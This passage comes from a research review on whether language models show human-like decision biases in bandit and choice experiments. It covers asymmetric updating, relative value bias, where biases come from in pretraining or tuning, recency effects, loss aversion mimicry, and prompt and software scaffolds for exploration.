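This inflation doesn't affect an untried arm, whose value stays where it started. Suppose two arms both start at 0.5, the learner always picks the one it values more, and its first pull wins. That arm's value rises to 0.65, and it takes three losses in a row to bring it below 0.5 and send the learner to the other arm. With a rate of 0.2 in both directions, the value would rise to 0.6 after the win and fall to 0.48 after the first loss, so the learner would switch after a single loss. With the rates of 0.87 and 0.10 fitted to Claude, it would take six losses in a row.

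Trying both arms does not fully solve the problem. At Claude's fitted learning rates, the estimated value of an arm that pays 25% of the time settles at 0.74, and that of an arm that pays 75% of the time settles at 0.96. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.22, so even a little randomness in the choices will lead to the worse arm more often than it would with the true gap.

The fitted rates summarise Claude's choices and need not correspond to anything inside the model. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could produce the same pattern. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) suggests one through its fits, which use a single learning rate per agent. The rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22 when all arms were equally rewarding and between 0.17 and 0.33 when one was better, and choices were often close to deterministic. An agent that learns slowly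 and always picks the arm it currently values most will also stay on one arm, even if it gives no extra weight to better-than-expected rewards.

### Preferring $18 to $33

Relative value bias means valuing an option by how it compared with its earlier alternatives rather than by what it paid. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested for this bias with eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. The machines paid an average of $15 and $18 in the first pair, $21 and $24 in the second, $27 and $30 in the third, and $33 and $36 in the last, with individual payouts varying by about a dollar. Each choice added a line to the prompt showing both machines' payouts. After seeing each pair five times, the model chose between the machines in each of the 28 possible pairs, with the full record still in the prompt but no new feedback.

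An agent that compares dollar amounts should prefer the $21 machine to the $18 one, but an agent that remembers which machine paid more than the one it was paired with may prefer the $18 machine. GPT-4 Turbo tended to make this mistake, but only when the difference was $3. Llama 2 70B showed no clear bias at first. Hayes and colleagues then rewrote the record so that each line stated how many dollars more or less one machine had paid than the other. With this change, both models showed a strong bias, and Llama 2 chose the $33 machine over the $18 machine in only 6 of 30 runs.

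A larger study, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025), ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five tasks from experiments with people, for 1,200 runs in all. The table shows how often the models picked the option that had usually beaten those it was originally paired with, averaged over the four models. The second column shows how often a reward-maximising agent would pick that option. Bold figures are significantly above that rate.

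| Task | Ideal agent | Neutral record | Record with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pairs, small wins and losses in euros | 62.5% | 64.3% | **77.6%** |
| Two pairs, points | 75.0% | 73.8% | **78.7%** |
| Four pairs, $15 to $36 | 62.5% | **72.1%** | **92.6%** |
| Two pairs and two triplets, $14 to $86 | 96.9% | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| Four pairs, two with a usual winner that pays less on average | 50.0% | **57.7%** | **72.1%** |

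The task with triplets never set a past winner against a better-paying past loser, so it could not have revealed the bias. The bias appeared in all four tasks that could reveal it when the record included comparisons, and in two of them when the record was neutral. The comparisons raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it on the new pairs from 77% to 73%. Hayes and colleagues note a similar trade-off in people.

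They also fitted a learning model in which the value of a reward is a weighted average of two numbers:

$$v = (1-\omega)\,x_{\text{abs}} + \omega\,x_{\text{rel}}.$$

Here $x_{\text{abs}}$ is the reward's position in the range of all rewards so far, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and $x_{\text{rel}}$ is its position among that round's rewards alone. In a pair, the better reward gets an $x_{\text{rel}}$ of 1 and the worse one 0. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), the preprint of the larger study, reports an average weight $\omega$ of 0.13 with a neutral record and 0.26 with comparisons.

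Even these small weights are enough to reverse some choices. If each machine in the dollar task paid exactly its average, the $18 machine would have an $x_{\text{abs}}$ of 1/7 and the $21 machine 2/7. The $18 machine then gets the higher value when $\omega$ exceeds 0.125, which fits a bias that appears only at differences of $3. At a weight of 0.26, its value is still lower than the $27 machine's. It would need a weight above 0.42 to beat the $33 machine, so Llama 2's choices must have depended on comparisons far more heavily than these averages suggest.

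The same fits showed asymmetric updating in these newer models. With a neutral record, the learning rate was 0.48 for outcomes that confirmed a choice and 0.17 for outcomes that went against it. The two biases partly overlap, since a model with unequal learning rates and no relative weighting reproduced some, but not all, of the preference for past winners.

Relative value bias shows that an agent can choose badly even when it has all the information it needs. The bias is not a failure to explore, because the models saw both payouts in every round and had nothing to gain from trying a neglected machine. Poor memory cannot explain it either, because every payout was still in the prompt. In the first study, asking the models to estimate each machine's payout before choosing nearly eliminated the bias, so they could evidently use the dollar amounts.

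All four models in the larger study had been tuned for chat or instructions. To test whether the bias exists without this tuning, Hayes and colleagues ran the dollar task on gemma-7b, a Google model trained only to predict text. When the record included comparisons, the model chose past winners 91% of the time, compared with 62.5% for an ideal agent. When the record was neutral, it chose them 61% of the time. Hayes and colleagues describe the biases as robust in the preprint's main text, but in the appendix they report no obvious bias with the neutral record and only weak signs of learning. The appendix is more accurate, because the experiment shows that an untuned model can follow comparisons someone else has written into the record but gives no sign that it makes them by itself. Hayes and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

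### Pretraining or later tuning?

If biases come from human text in general, they should be present after pretraining, and later tuning should change them little. Early comparisons gave conflicting results. Tang and Kejriwal describe a 2024 study in which instruction-tuned models were more biased than their untuned versions. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) mentions both that finding and an opposite one by Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that intuitive biases in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

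Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the causes experimentally in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the two sets of instructions that developers had used to tune them. They used three random seeds for each combination and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Each bias score compares answers to a neutral question with answers to the same question plus a biasing element, such as an anchor. Scores range from -1 to 1, and a positive score means the bias is in the same direction as in humans.

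The tuned models resembled each other more when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared instructions. The silhouette score, which measures how distinct groups are, is near 0 when there is no separation and 1 when the separation is perfect. It was 0.104 when Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instructions, and 0.014 at random. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

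The ranking of the two causes is fairly convincing, but the effect is modest. Models with different pretraining were about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size too.

The direction of the scores is a bigger problem for the inheritance view. Before tuning, OLMo scored almost exactly zero on the certainty effect (an excessive preference for sure outcomes) and close to zero on belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable). After its original tuning, it scored -0.13 on the certainty effect and -0.32 on belief bias for valid arguments, the opposite of the human pattern, while T5 scored 0.17 and 0.50. Most of the retuned models kept the direction of their pretrained model. So pretraining seems to have a lasting effect on bias, but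 the resulting bias is not always human-like. Itzhak and colleagues describe this effect as a latent bias that tuning brings out. The near-zero scores before tuning are compatible with this idea but are not direct evidence for it.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how a misleading cue in a multiple-choice question, such as "I think the answer is B", makes a model give up a correct answer. They traced the effect to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. In three of five models, resetting eight heads to their state without the cue undid 69% to 92% of the changed answers. Copying these heads' weights from the untuned model into the tuned one made almost no difference, so tuning had not built the bias into these heads. But tuning an untuned Llama model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant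 answering questions, none with a misleading cue, was enough to make it follow cues in a chat. The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports the seemingly opposite result that untuned models almost never follow such cues, and that tuning amplifies the internal signal behind them three- to fivefold. Question format might explain part of the conflict. Gupta and colleagues found that most untuned models rarely answer correctly in a chat format, so there are few correct answers for the cues to change. In plain text, the same models often followed the cues. However, *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested a newer OLMo model after each stage of training and found that pretraining and the first round of tuning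 accounted for a large share of its biases, and that every later stage added more.

In the experiments of *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations*, one untuned model, Qwen 2.5, did follow cues, but this behavior may not come from human text alone. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so it could have picked up habits from those models before any tuning.

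Neither Itzhak and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues used bandit tasks. The only evidence about asymmetric updating and relative value bias in a model before tuning comes from the gemma-7b experiment, which used a single task.

### The same asymmetry without any text

The main rival explanation is that learning more from good news is a sensible way to play. Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two-armed tasks. The networks' input contained no language, only their previous action, the resulting reward and a little information about the round. Training rewarded them for their total winnings over many games, each with newly drawn odds. They outperformed both Claude and the human participants. The same learning models, fitted to the networks' choices, showed all of Claude's patterns: more weight on good news about the machine they chose, more weight on bad news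 about the one they passed over, and equal weight on both when they did not control the choice.

The pattern can therefore arise without human text. Schubert and colleagues suggest that even in people, the asymmetry may be a rational response to such tasks rather than a bias.

A defender of inheritance can answer that the asymmetry may have a different cause in language models than in the small networks. The small networks were trained to win games, whereas predicting text does not reward a model for winning at slot machines. Both explanations could also be true, if people adapted to problems of this kind and their writing passed the asymmetry on to models. A task in which the asymmetry lowers rewards would help to distinguish the explanations. An agent that can adapt to the task should lose the asymmetry there, while one that merely copied it from people should keep it, since people stay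 optimistic in some situations where optimism doesn't help them. Schubert and colleagues left that test to future work.

There may also be less to explain than either side assumes. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated a player with no bias, one that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the better-looking of two arms. If this player starts with no opinion about an arm and has seen $n$ of its results, the next result $r$ changes its estimate $Q$ by

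$$\frac{1}{n+3}\,(r - Q).$$

The unbiased player's learning rate is the same for good and bad surprises, but it falls from 1/3 for the first result to 1/13 for the eleventh. When Godara fitted the usual model with constant learning rates to this player's choices, the fitted rates were higher for good news than bad about the chosen arm, and higher for bad news than good about the other arm. This pattern is characteristic of confirmation bias. It appeared because an unbiased player switches arms less as evidence builds up, and a model with constant rates can reproduce that decline only if the rates are unequal.

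This weakens both explanations. Schubert and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues compared only models with constant learning rates, but an agent that averages the payouts in its prompt has a falling rate. The small networks also roughly match the players Godara simulated, since this sort of training tends to produce nearly optimal Bayesian play. The fitting method may therefore have produced the small networks' asymmetry and part of Claude's. The small networks also showed the reversal for the unchosen machine and the even treatment of other people's choices, so neither pattern shows whether the fitting method caused the asymmetry. Fitting a falling learning rate to the language models' choices would test this more directly.

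Relative value bias is better evidence of a human-like bias than asymmetric updating is, because a well-adapted agent that can see the whole record has no reason to choose an $18 machine over a $33 one, whatever its learning rate. The bias may still depend more on the layout of the text than on anything learned about people. When Hayes and colleagues put each payout on its own line and removed the round labels in their first study, GPT-4 Turbo's bias nearly disappeared, although Llama 2's hardly changed.

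## The view that the likeness to human bias is superficial

If language models inherited their biases from people, their choices should resemble people's round by round as well as on average. On this view, the round-by-round choices mostly differ, so similar error rates are weak evidence of a shared source.

"Human-like" can mean three things here. It can mean that models and people make the same error about equally often on average. It can mean that their choices also follow the same pattern from trial to trial, so that the same outcomes make both switch. Or it can mean that the error has the same cause in both.

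### Why equal averages prove little

In the earlier example, a safe button always pays 0, and a risky button, slightly worse on average, pays 1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 10. An agent that picks whichever button paid more in the last round presses the risky one 90% of the time, because it pays more in 90% of rounds. So does an agent that recalls one past round at random and picks the button that paid more in that round. But after a loss of 10, the first agent always switches to the safe button, while the second hardly changes its behavior, since the loss is only one of many rounds it might recall.

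Now suppose an agent recalls $k$ past rounds at random, with $k$ no greater than 10, and picks the button with the better average among them. One loss outweighs up to nine gains, so the agent picks the risky button only if it recalls no loss at all:

$$P(\text{risky}) = 0.9^{k}.$$

With three recalled rounds, the rate is 73%, close to people's 71% in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment. But an agent that copies the last winner in about half of the rounds and presses at random in the rest would also reach 71%.

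Psychologists have had the same difficulty with people. In *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) reanalysed the choices of 246 people who learned about three options from feedback. An earlier analysis concluded that about a third of them attended almost entirely to the latest outcome. Erev et al. argued instead that people average over a small random sample of past trials. Both accounts reproduced the most striking average result, that a tax on one risky option could raise the accident rate by pushing people to a worse one. But they differed on how much more often people would choose an option right after it had paid best. The median difference in the data was 16 percentage points. The sampling account predicted about the same, and the latest-outcome account predicted 41.

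Even a trial-by-trial match between models' and people's choices would not establish a shared cause. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes predicting people's choices from explaining them, and points out that a model can predict well from regularities in the data without recovering the process that produced them. This distinction is central to the dispute over Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's responses well, but *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism.

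A mismatch between people and models is more informative than a match. If they respond differently to the same outcomes, their choices can't come from the same process with the same settings.

### Four tasks with nothing to explore

Horowitz and Plonsky compared 110 people with agents built on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two inexpensive models from 2024. Each person or agent did one of four tasks, choosing between options A and B for 100 trials. After every choice they saw the payoffs of both options, so they never needed to choose an option just to learn about it.

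The agents received the history either as an ongoing chat or as a full list repeated in every prompt. For each task, 40 agents ran with each combination of model and history format. At least 25 people faced each task. Temperature made very little difference, so the results are for the default setting of 1. The table shows how often each group chose option B. Option B is worse than A on average only in the first task.

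| A pays | B pays | Gemini, list | Gemini, chat | GPT, list | GPT, chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 (90%) or -10 | 74% | 85% | 90% | 82% | 71% |
| Always 0 | -1 (90%) or 10 | 16% | 14% | 33% | 49% | 28% |
| 6 or 0, equal odds | 8 or 0, in the same rounds as A | 96% | 67% | 77% | 59% | 91% |
| 6 or 0, equal odds | 9 or 0, only when A pays 0 | 61% | 50% | 53% | 51% | 65% |

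In the first two tasks, people and agents both chose as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. All four kinds of agent underweighted it more than people did in the first task, but only the Gemini agents did so in the second. The other two tasks test the correlation effect, a human tendency to learn to choose the better option quickly if it never pays less than the other in any round, and slowly if it often pays less. B's average advantage is larger in the last task than in the third (4.5 against 3), but B pays less than A in half the rounds of the last task, and both people and agents chose it less often there.

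Judged by these averages alone, the agents share two human biases, but one of the averages may have another explanation. The 49% for GPT in chat format looks like mild neglect of the rare gain. However, 92% of that agent's choices in the task matched a simple rule of repeating a choice after a positive payoff and otherwise switching. Neither A's constant 0 nor B's usual -1 is positive, so an agent following the rule alternates between the options except after a gain of 10. It would choose B in about 53% of rounds without weighing the rare outcome.

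### The rounds after a rare outcome

Horowitz and Plonsky then examined how the agents chose after the risky option produced its rare outcome. On the next trial the agents reacted strongly, largely avoiding the risky button after a loss of 10 and favouring it after a gain of 10. The reaction had almost disappeared one trial later.

The rare outcome influenced people's choices least three trials after it occurred. At that point, they were most likely to choose the risky option if the outcome had been a loss and least likely to choose it if it had been a gain. The outcome's influence then grew. In earlier experiments with people, it peaked about 12 to 15 trials after the outcome and then faded.

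A person could not produce this wave simply by learning at a different speed from a model. In the trial-and-error model with a constant learning rate $\alpha$, an outcome seen $k$ trials ago has a weight of

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)^{k-1}.$$

With any constant learning rate, an outcome has the most weight on the next trial and less on each later one, so it cannot matter more after 12 trials than after three. A high rate roughly reproduces the agents' behaviour, and other researchers fitted a high rate to Claude's responses to good news.

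The usual explanation is that people look for patterns. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015) showed that a wave can arise if people base a choice on earlier moments that followed the same sequence of outcomes. Suppose someone has just seen a loss followed by two gains and recalls other times when this happened. There will be few of them, and in most the next outcome was an ordinary gain, so the risky button looks safe. Once the loss has dropped out of the remembered sequence, the person recalls times that followed a run of gains. There are many of these, and some ended in a loss, so the button looks dangerous again. In published data the wave was even stronger than these rules predicted.

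*Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* reports that the wave follows rare losses only if people see what both options paid. In a bandit task, the chooser sees only one arm's reward, so the absence of a wave after rare losses would be uninformative.

People also tend to switch after a surprise, even if the surprise favours what they have just chosen. In the first task, people who had chosen the safe button moved to the risky one 58% of the time after seeing that it had lost 10, compared with 48% after seeing that it had paid its usual 1. People who had pressed the risky button left it 33% of the time after a loss, compared with 22% after a gain. These reactions largely cancel out when weighted by how often people chose each button, giving a 69% chance of a risky choice after an ordinary gain and 64% after a loss. The agents moved towards whatever had just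 paid more and showed no such switching against the evidence.

Averaged over the four tasks, the last-winner rule matched 78% to 91% of the agents' choices and 67% of people's. The raw figures understate the difference, because even someone who ignores the last round will often match the rule by accident. In the first task, a person who presses the risky button 71% of the time without looking at the last outcome would match it in

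$$0.71 \times 0.9 + 0.29 \times 0.1 \approx 67\%$$

of rounds, which is exactly the match for people in that task. The same calculation gives 82% for the GPT agent that received a list, whose actual match was 98%. In the last task accidental agreement is 50% for everybody. People reached 58%, and both chat agents followed the rule in 100% of their choices.

The Gemini agent with the full list was a partial exception. It picked the option with the better average record in 96% of rounds in the third task, and it slowly learned to favour the better option in the last task. Even so, agents given the complete record in every prompt usually did not use it.

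Horowitz and Plonsky suggest, but did not test, that the agents favour recent outcomes because they are built to predict the next word, for which recent text usually matters most. They also suggest that surprise cannot affect a language model because it has no expectations. This is less convincing, because a model trained to predict text assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the record.

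GPT-4 stayed on one button for long stretches in the five-button task, which looks unlike the behavior of agents that chase the last winner. The difference may come from the feedback. A bandit agent sees only the reward from the arm it chose, so it often has no other winning arm to switch to.

### Loss aversion copied from the prompt

A model can also make a human error through a process that people presumably do not use. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) argue in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that models copy the behaviour a text describes even if the text gives no good reason to do so. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, with 100 agents per model in each condition.

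The first experiments used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which the prompt described as equal in value. One version added that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and gave similar examples. The agents then chose between a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability and a sure amount in one of the currencies. When the sure amount was also 10, following people's preference did not lower the expected payoff, and 37.5% of agents took the sure amount in the favoured currency but not in the other. When the sure amount was 5, half of the lottery's expected value, 17% still showed this pattern.

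The second experiment used examples such as people preferring 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were equal. The agents favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. Yechiam and Tarabeih overstate the case when they call this illogical, because the prompt also said that people tend to treat the currencies differently. Its closest comparison, a preference for 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, rules out people valuing Tanas more than 1.5% above Tenits but allows any premium for Tenits. A careful reader might therefore also guess that people favour Tenits. No people answered these questions, so the experiment cannot show that people would have reasoned better.

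The other experiments offered coin tosses that won $6 or lost an amount starting at $2. First the agents read about an invented study whose participants were either loss averse or the opposite, gain seeking. Yechiam and Tarabeih scored loss aversion by dividing $6 by the largest loss an agent accepted and by the smallest it refused, and averaging the two results. An agent with no loss aversion that takes every favourable bet and turns down the even one scores

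$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{6}{5}+\frac{6}{6}\right) = 1.1.$$

Qwen averaged 1.74 after reading about loss-averse participants and about 0.93 after reading about gain-seeking ones. GPT-4o's averages differed less, at about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the size of the invented study from 43 participants to 10,583 made almost no difference.

The agents then read the abstract of a real meta-analysis, either one reporting that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains or one reporting a ratio of 1.07. GPT-4o scored 1.79 after the first, roughly the score of an agent that refuses to risk $4 for an even chance of winning $6, and 1.04 after the second. With the full papers in place of the abstracts, the scores were 1.52 and 1.08. Qwen's scores differed in the same direction but by much less, at 1.17 after the first and 1.05 after the second. The agents adopted loss aversion even though the papers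 describe it as a bias.

People's loss aversion does not come from having just read a meta-analysis, so these results support the claim that the same bias can have different causes in people and models. They are weaker evidence about where a model's biases originally come from. With no abstract to read, GPT-4o scored 1.09, which Yechiam and Tarabeih describe as a very minor loss-aversion bias, but an agent without any bias could score the same. The prompt with the abstracts also told the agents to answer using only the information provided, so some of the apparent mimicry may be the agent following that instruction by answering as the people in the paper would.

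The copying was also easy to weaken. When GPT-4o had to decide on all the lotteries together, the described participants affected its choices only where the win and the loss were equal, so that copying them cost nothing. The model could still have inherited a bias from text by copying the behaviour described there. But it would then reproduce people's reported behaviour without sharing the causes of that behaviour.

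### Larger and newer models

Horowitz and Plonsky ran their wave test on two small models, and they call for repeated checks as models change. Yechiam and Tarabeih published in August 2026 but used models from 2024. Other experiments have since found that stronger models differ from people, though in other tasks.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models, including the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with 360 people, most of them young students. In a task with four decks of cards, two of which lose money in the long run, every model scored better than people. By the last ten rounds, people divided their choices about equally between the two good decks, whereas each model preferred one of them. In another task, the rule for matching cards changed without warning. People mostly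 made scattered errors, but four of the five models mostly made errors by sticking to the old rule. In these tasks, the models do not resemble people even in their average error rates.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between standard and premium products. Every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt suggested a treat or an upgrade than when it suggested a routine purchase. People do the same, and one theory of human choice holds that such cues make them care less about price and more about quality. In the ten models where the researchers could measure both changes, the two appeared together in 26% of the combinations of model and cue, about the 25% expected if each change were equally likely to go in either direction. The human side of the comparison comes from theory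 and earlier studies, so a matched experiment might change the result of this comparison.

Some of the mismatch may come from the tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of experiments with 208,021 people and measured the probability each model gave to each person's responses. In nearly every comparison, the untuned model predicted people's responses better than its tuned version did. The effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training. But in the Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even as the untuned models became better at predicting people.

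This complicates the claim that the likeness is superficial. Horowitz and Plonsky tested only tuned models, and an untuned one might match people's round-by-round choices more closely. But predicting the next response in a person's transcript is a different task from making a choice. A model could predict that people will switch after a surprise and still choose the last round's winner itself.

### Does the cause matter to a user?

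Someone who hands a decision to an agent may care only about the result. In Horowitz and Plonsky's first task, each press of the risky button loses 0.1 points on average. Over 100 rounds, the agents would lose between 7.4 and 9 points and people about 7.1, whatever the reasons for their choices. On this reply, a shared average error is a useful warning even if the likeness goes no further, since developers can use research on people to decide where to look for serious mistakes. Such an error can also be enough to predict the direction of an effect. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models reproduced the direction of human effects in operations-management experiments, such as deciding how much stock to order, although the sizes differed.

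The reply holds as long as the task stays the same. If the winning option alternated from round to round, an agent that copied the last winner would be wrong every time, whereas people who look for patterns should notice the alternation. Horowitz and Plonsky propose a test of this kind but have not run it. If many agents saw the same rare loss, most would abandon the risky option and return to it two rounds later, while the share of people choosing it would hardly change. A researcher who used the agents as stand-ins for people would predict average behavior correctly but greatly overestimate the reaction to a rare loss.

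The cause also affects which remedy is likely to work. If an agent neglects older outcomes in its prompt, a program that computes each option's average outcome could help, although repeating the raw list of outcomes did little. If the agent has copied a bias from a document, its developer would do better to change what it reads or have it compare several decisions at once.

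## The view that better prompts and surrounding software fix the failures

If an agent neglects or miscounts older outcomes, software can keep the count. More generally, engineers who hold this view think language models choose well once something else has summarised the history for them, so the failures come from how people prompt and support the models. Two results fit this view. The one prompt that worked for GPT-4 in 2024 included a summarised history, and Gemma 2 played well after software had made it press every button once. If the view is right, whether a model can explore unaided would matter about as much as whether it can multiply long numbers without a calculator.

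The remedies differ in how much of the decision they leave to the model.

| Remedy | What software does | What the model still does |
|---|---|---|
| Hint to explore | Nothing | Keeps the tally, judges uncertainty and chooses |
| Summarised history | Counts pulls and averages rewards | Judges uncertainty and chooses |
| UCB values in the prompt | Also computes each arm's exploration bonus | Adds two numbers per arm and picks the largest sum |
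| Algorithm chooses among the model's candidates | Learns from rewards and makes every choice | Proposes a short list of options at the start |
| Algorithm chooses using the model's estimates | Scores the arms and picks one | Predicts each arm's reward |
| Known exploration algorithm carried out in steps | Fixes the order of the steps | Updates beliefs, draws a hypothesis and acts on it |

### Hints and summaries

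Krishnamurthy and colleagues had a reason for each change to their basic prompt. A hint, or the story about advertisements, might remind the model of bandit algorithms, which websites often use for recommendations. A summary would help a model that makes arithmetic errors or does not realise it should tally the results. Asking for probabilities would help a model that knows how often to pick each button but cannot randomise properly.

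Hints have the weakest record. In preliminary bandit tests for *Exploration with Foundation Models*, neither encouraging "an efficient exploration approach" nor stating the number of trials improved performance. Knowing the number of trials should help, because the value of exploring depends on how many remain.

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested summaries on a larger scale, with 16 bandit tasks and four Google models. The tasks had 5 or 20 arms, which were either videos with meaningless codes or clothes with descriptive names. The prompts printed in the paper for these tasks all include advice to balance exploration and exploitation, so the comparison shows what a summary adds to that advice.

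Their main measure is a win rate. They compared each agent with every other agent on every task, over 30 runs, and counted a win when one earned significantly more reward than the other.

| History in the prompt | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 7.6% | 10.5% | 27.7% | 45.5% |
| Summarised | 10.5% | 5.3% | 34.8% | 60.0% |
| Summarised, with UCB values | 4.9% | 4.1% | 32.2% | 59.6% |

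The summary clearly helped the strongest model, helped Flash somewhat and had no reliable effect on the two small models. UCB won 90.6% of its comparisons, so even the best-supported model fell well short of it.

### Leaving the model only a sum

In the last and most revealing row of the table, software calculated each arm's average reward and exploration bonus and printed both in the prompt. One sample prompt, for a fashion assistant, lists an exploration bonus of 1.00 for every item, and an exploitation value of 1.00 for the one item that sold and 0.00 for the others. Nie and colleagues point out that, in theory, the model only has to add the two numbers for each item and choose the item with the largest total. A model that did this in every round would be carrying out UCB, and would win as often as UCB does.

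Over 1,000 rounds of the tasks with rewards of 1 or 0, Pro picked the best arm 23.9% of the time with the UCB values and 23.5% with the plain summary, compared with 65.0% for the UCB algorithm itself. Flash picked it 16.8% of the time with the UCB values and 10.7% with the plain summary. Random picking would score 12.5% if the average weights the 5-arm and 20-arm tasks equally.

Flash hardly explored. After 100 rounds with a summary, its least-tried arm had received only 10% of an even share of the pulls. Pro's had received 79%, close to UCB's 82%. Pro tried every arm early on but then seems to have settled on favourites too soon. With 20 arms, 100 rounds allow an average of only five pulls each, which is too few to find the best arm when the gap between arms is small.

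Nie and colleagues give a kinder reading of Pro. They fitted each agent's regret after $T$ rounds with

$$f(T) = \frac{\lambda_1 (\log T)^{\alpha}}{\Delta_{\min}} + \beta T + \lambda_2,$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap between the two best arms. If $\beta$ is zero, the average loss per round eventually vanishes, and they report that Pro nearly reached this with either kind of support. Its choices suggest otherwise, at least within 1,000 rounds. The published percentages imply that Pro, with the UCB values, picked the best arm in only about 26% of the last 250 rounds, against 72% for UCB.

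The prompt may be partly responsible. The sample prompts for these tasks label the two numbers but do not tell the model to add them, and they ask for a choice without asking the model to show its working. Explicitly telling the model to add the numbers and compare the totals might close much of the gap, but it would also leave no reason to use a language model, at least when the arms are anonymous.

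Nie and colleagues also tried showing the models five sample runs of UCB. This raised Flash's best win rate from 34.8% to 50.2%, but Pro's best fell slightly, from 60.0% to 56.4%. They suspect that hand-made examples disrupt the larger model's own reasoning. A prompt that helps one model can hurt another, so engineers have to test it on each model.

### Exploiting when there is nothing to explore

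An agent given a raw history has to work out which arm looks best and decide whether to pick it. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) separates these two jobs. The August 2026 version includes models as recent as GPT-5.2.

In their simplest test of exploitation, the model is shown the rewards from all five buttons in every past round and asked which button has the highest average. GPT-5-mini was right every time. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made more mistakes as the history grew and as the two best averages got closer. Errors in averaging therefore explain part of the older models' trouble with raw histories, as the engineers suspected, and newer models may not need a summary for a task this small. But perfect averaging would not have fixed GPT-4's failures, because always picking the highest average is greedy choice, which still stops choosing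 the best button in about half of all runs of the five-button task.

Harder tests used contextual bandits, in which each round comes with some information (the context) and the best arm depends on it. A film site, for example, knows something about each visitor. In the numerical version, the context is a list of numbers $z$, and the average reward of arm $a$ is

$$\mu(z,a) = \langle z, \theta_a\rangle + \gamma_a,$$

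a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, with weights that the model has to infer from past rounds. With one number, two buttons and 50 rounds, GPT-4 was almost always right. Performance fell as Harris and Slivkins added numbers, buttons and rounds. GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size.

Letting GPT-4 write and run Python code made it outperform GPT-5.2 on a task with two numbers and two buttons, but raised the experiment's cost from a few dollars to about $70 and its running time from under five minutes to more than six hours. Code did not help in a task described in words, where the model had to choose between actions such as petting an animal or pressing a button, and the reward depended on the time of day and what else was in the room. GPT-4o with code did worst of all the set-ups on that task. Although ordinary linear regression is the wrong model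 for such rewards, it picked the right action about 70% of the time and beat every language model, with or without help.

### When a summary is most of the solution

Krishnamurthy and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to the engineers' view. With many arms or contexts, an agent may try each combination only a few times, so a table of averages summarises very little. If a site offers 30 films to ten types of viewer, there are 300 combinations, and at least 100 are still untried after 200 visits. If the context is a list of precise numbers, no context ever repeats. Somebody then has to decide which past rounds resemble the present one, which is a large part of what the agent was supposed to learn.

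Harris and Slivkins tried three general-purpose fixes. One shows the model only the past rounds with contexts closest to the current one. Another groups past contexts into clusters and reports each arm's average reward within each cluster. The third makes many clusters and shows only the nearest few. In each case, the prompt presents the result as if it were the whole history.

All three methods worked on a task with two numbers, two buttons and 4,000 rounds, whose history was far too long to fit in GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 chose correctly about 80% to 90% of the time without a chain of thought, and 60% to 85% with one. On a task with five numbers, five buttons and 1,000 rounds, GPT-4o chose correctly about 50% of the time with the closest rounds, about 60% with the nearest clusters, and hardly more often than chance with plain clusters.

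They also used the film recommendation task from *EVOLvE*, with rewards from 0 to 5. Linear regression averaged 4.06.

| What the prompt shows | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 2.73 | 3.46 |
| 10 closest rounds | 3.86 | 3.83 |
| Nearest 5 of 40 clusters | 3.65 | 3.57 |
| 10 clusters | 2.59 | 2.45 |

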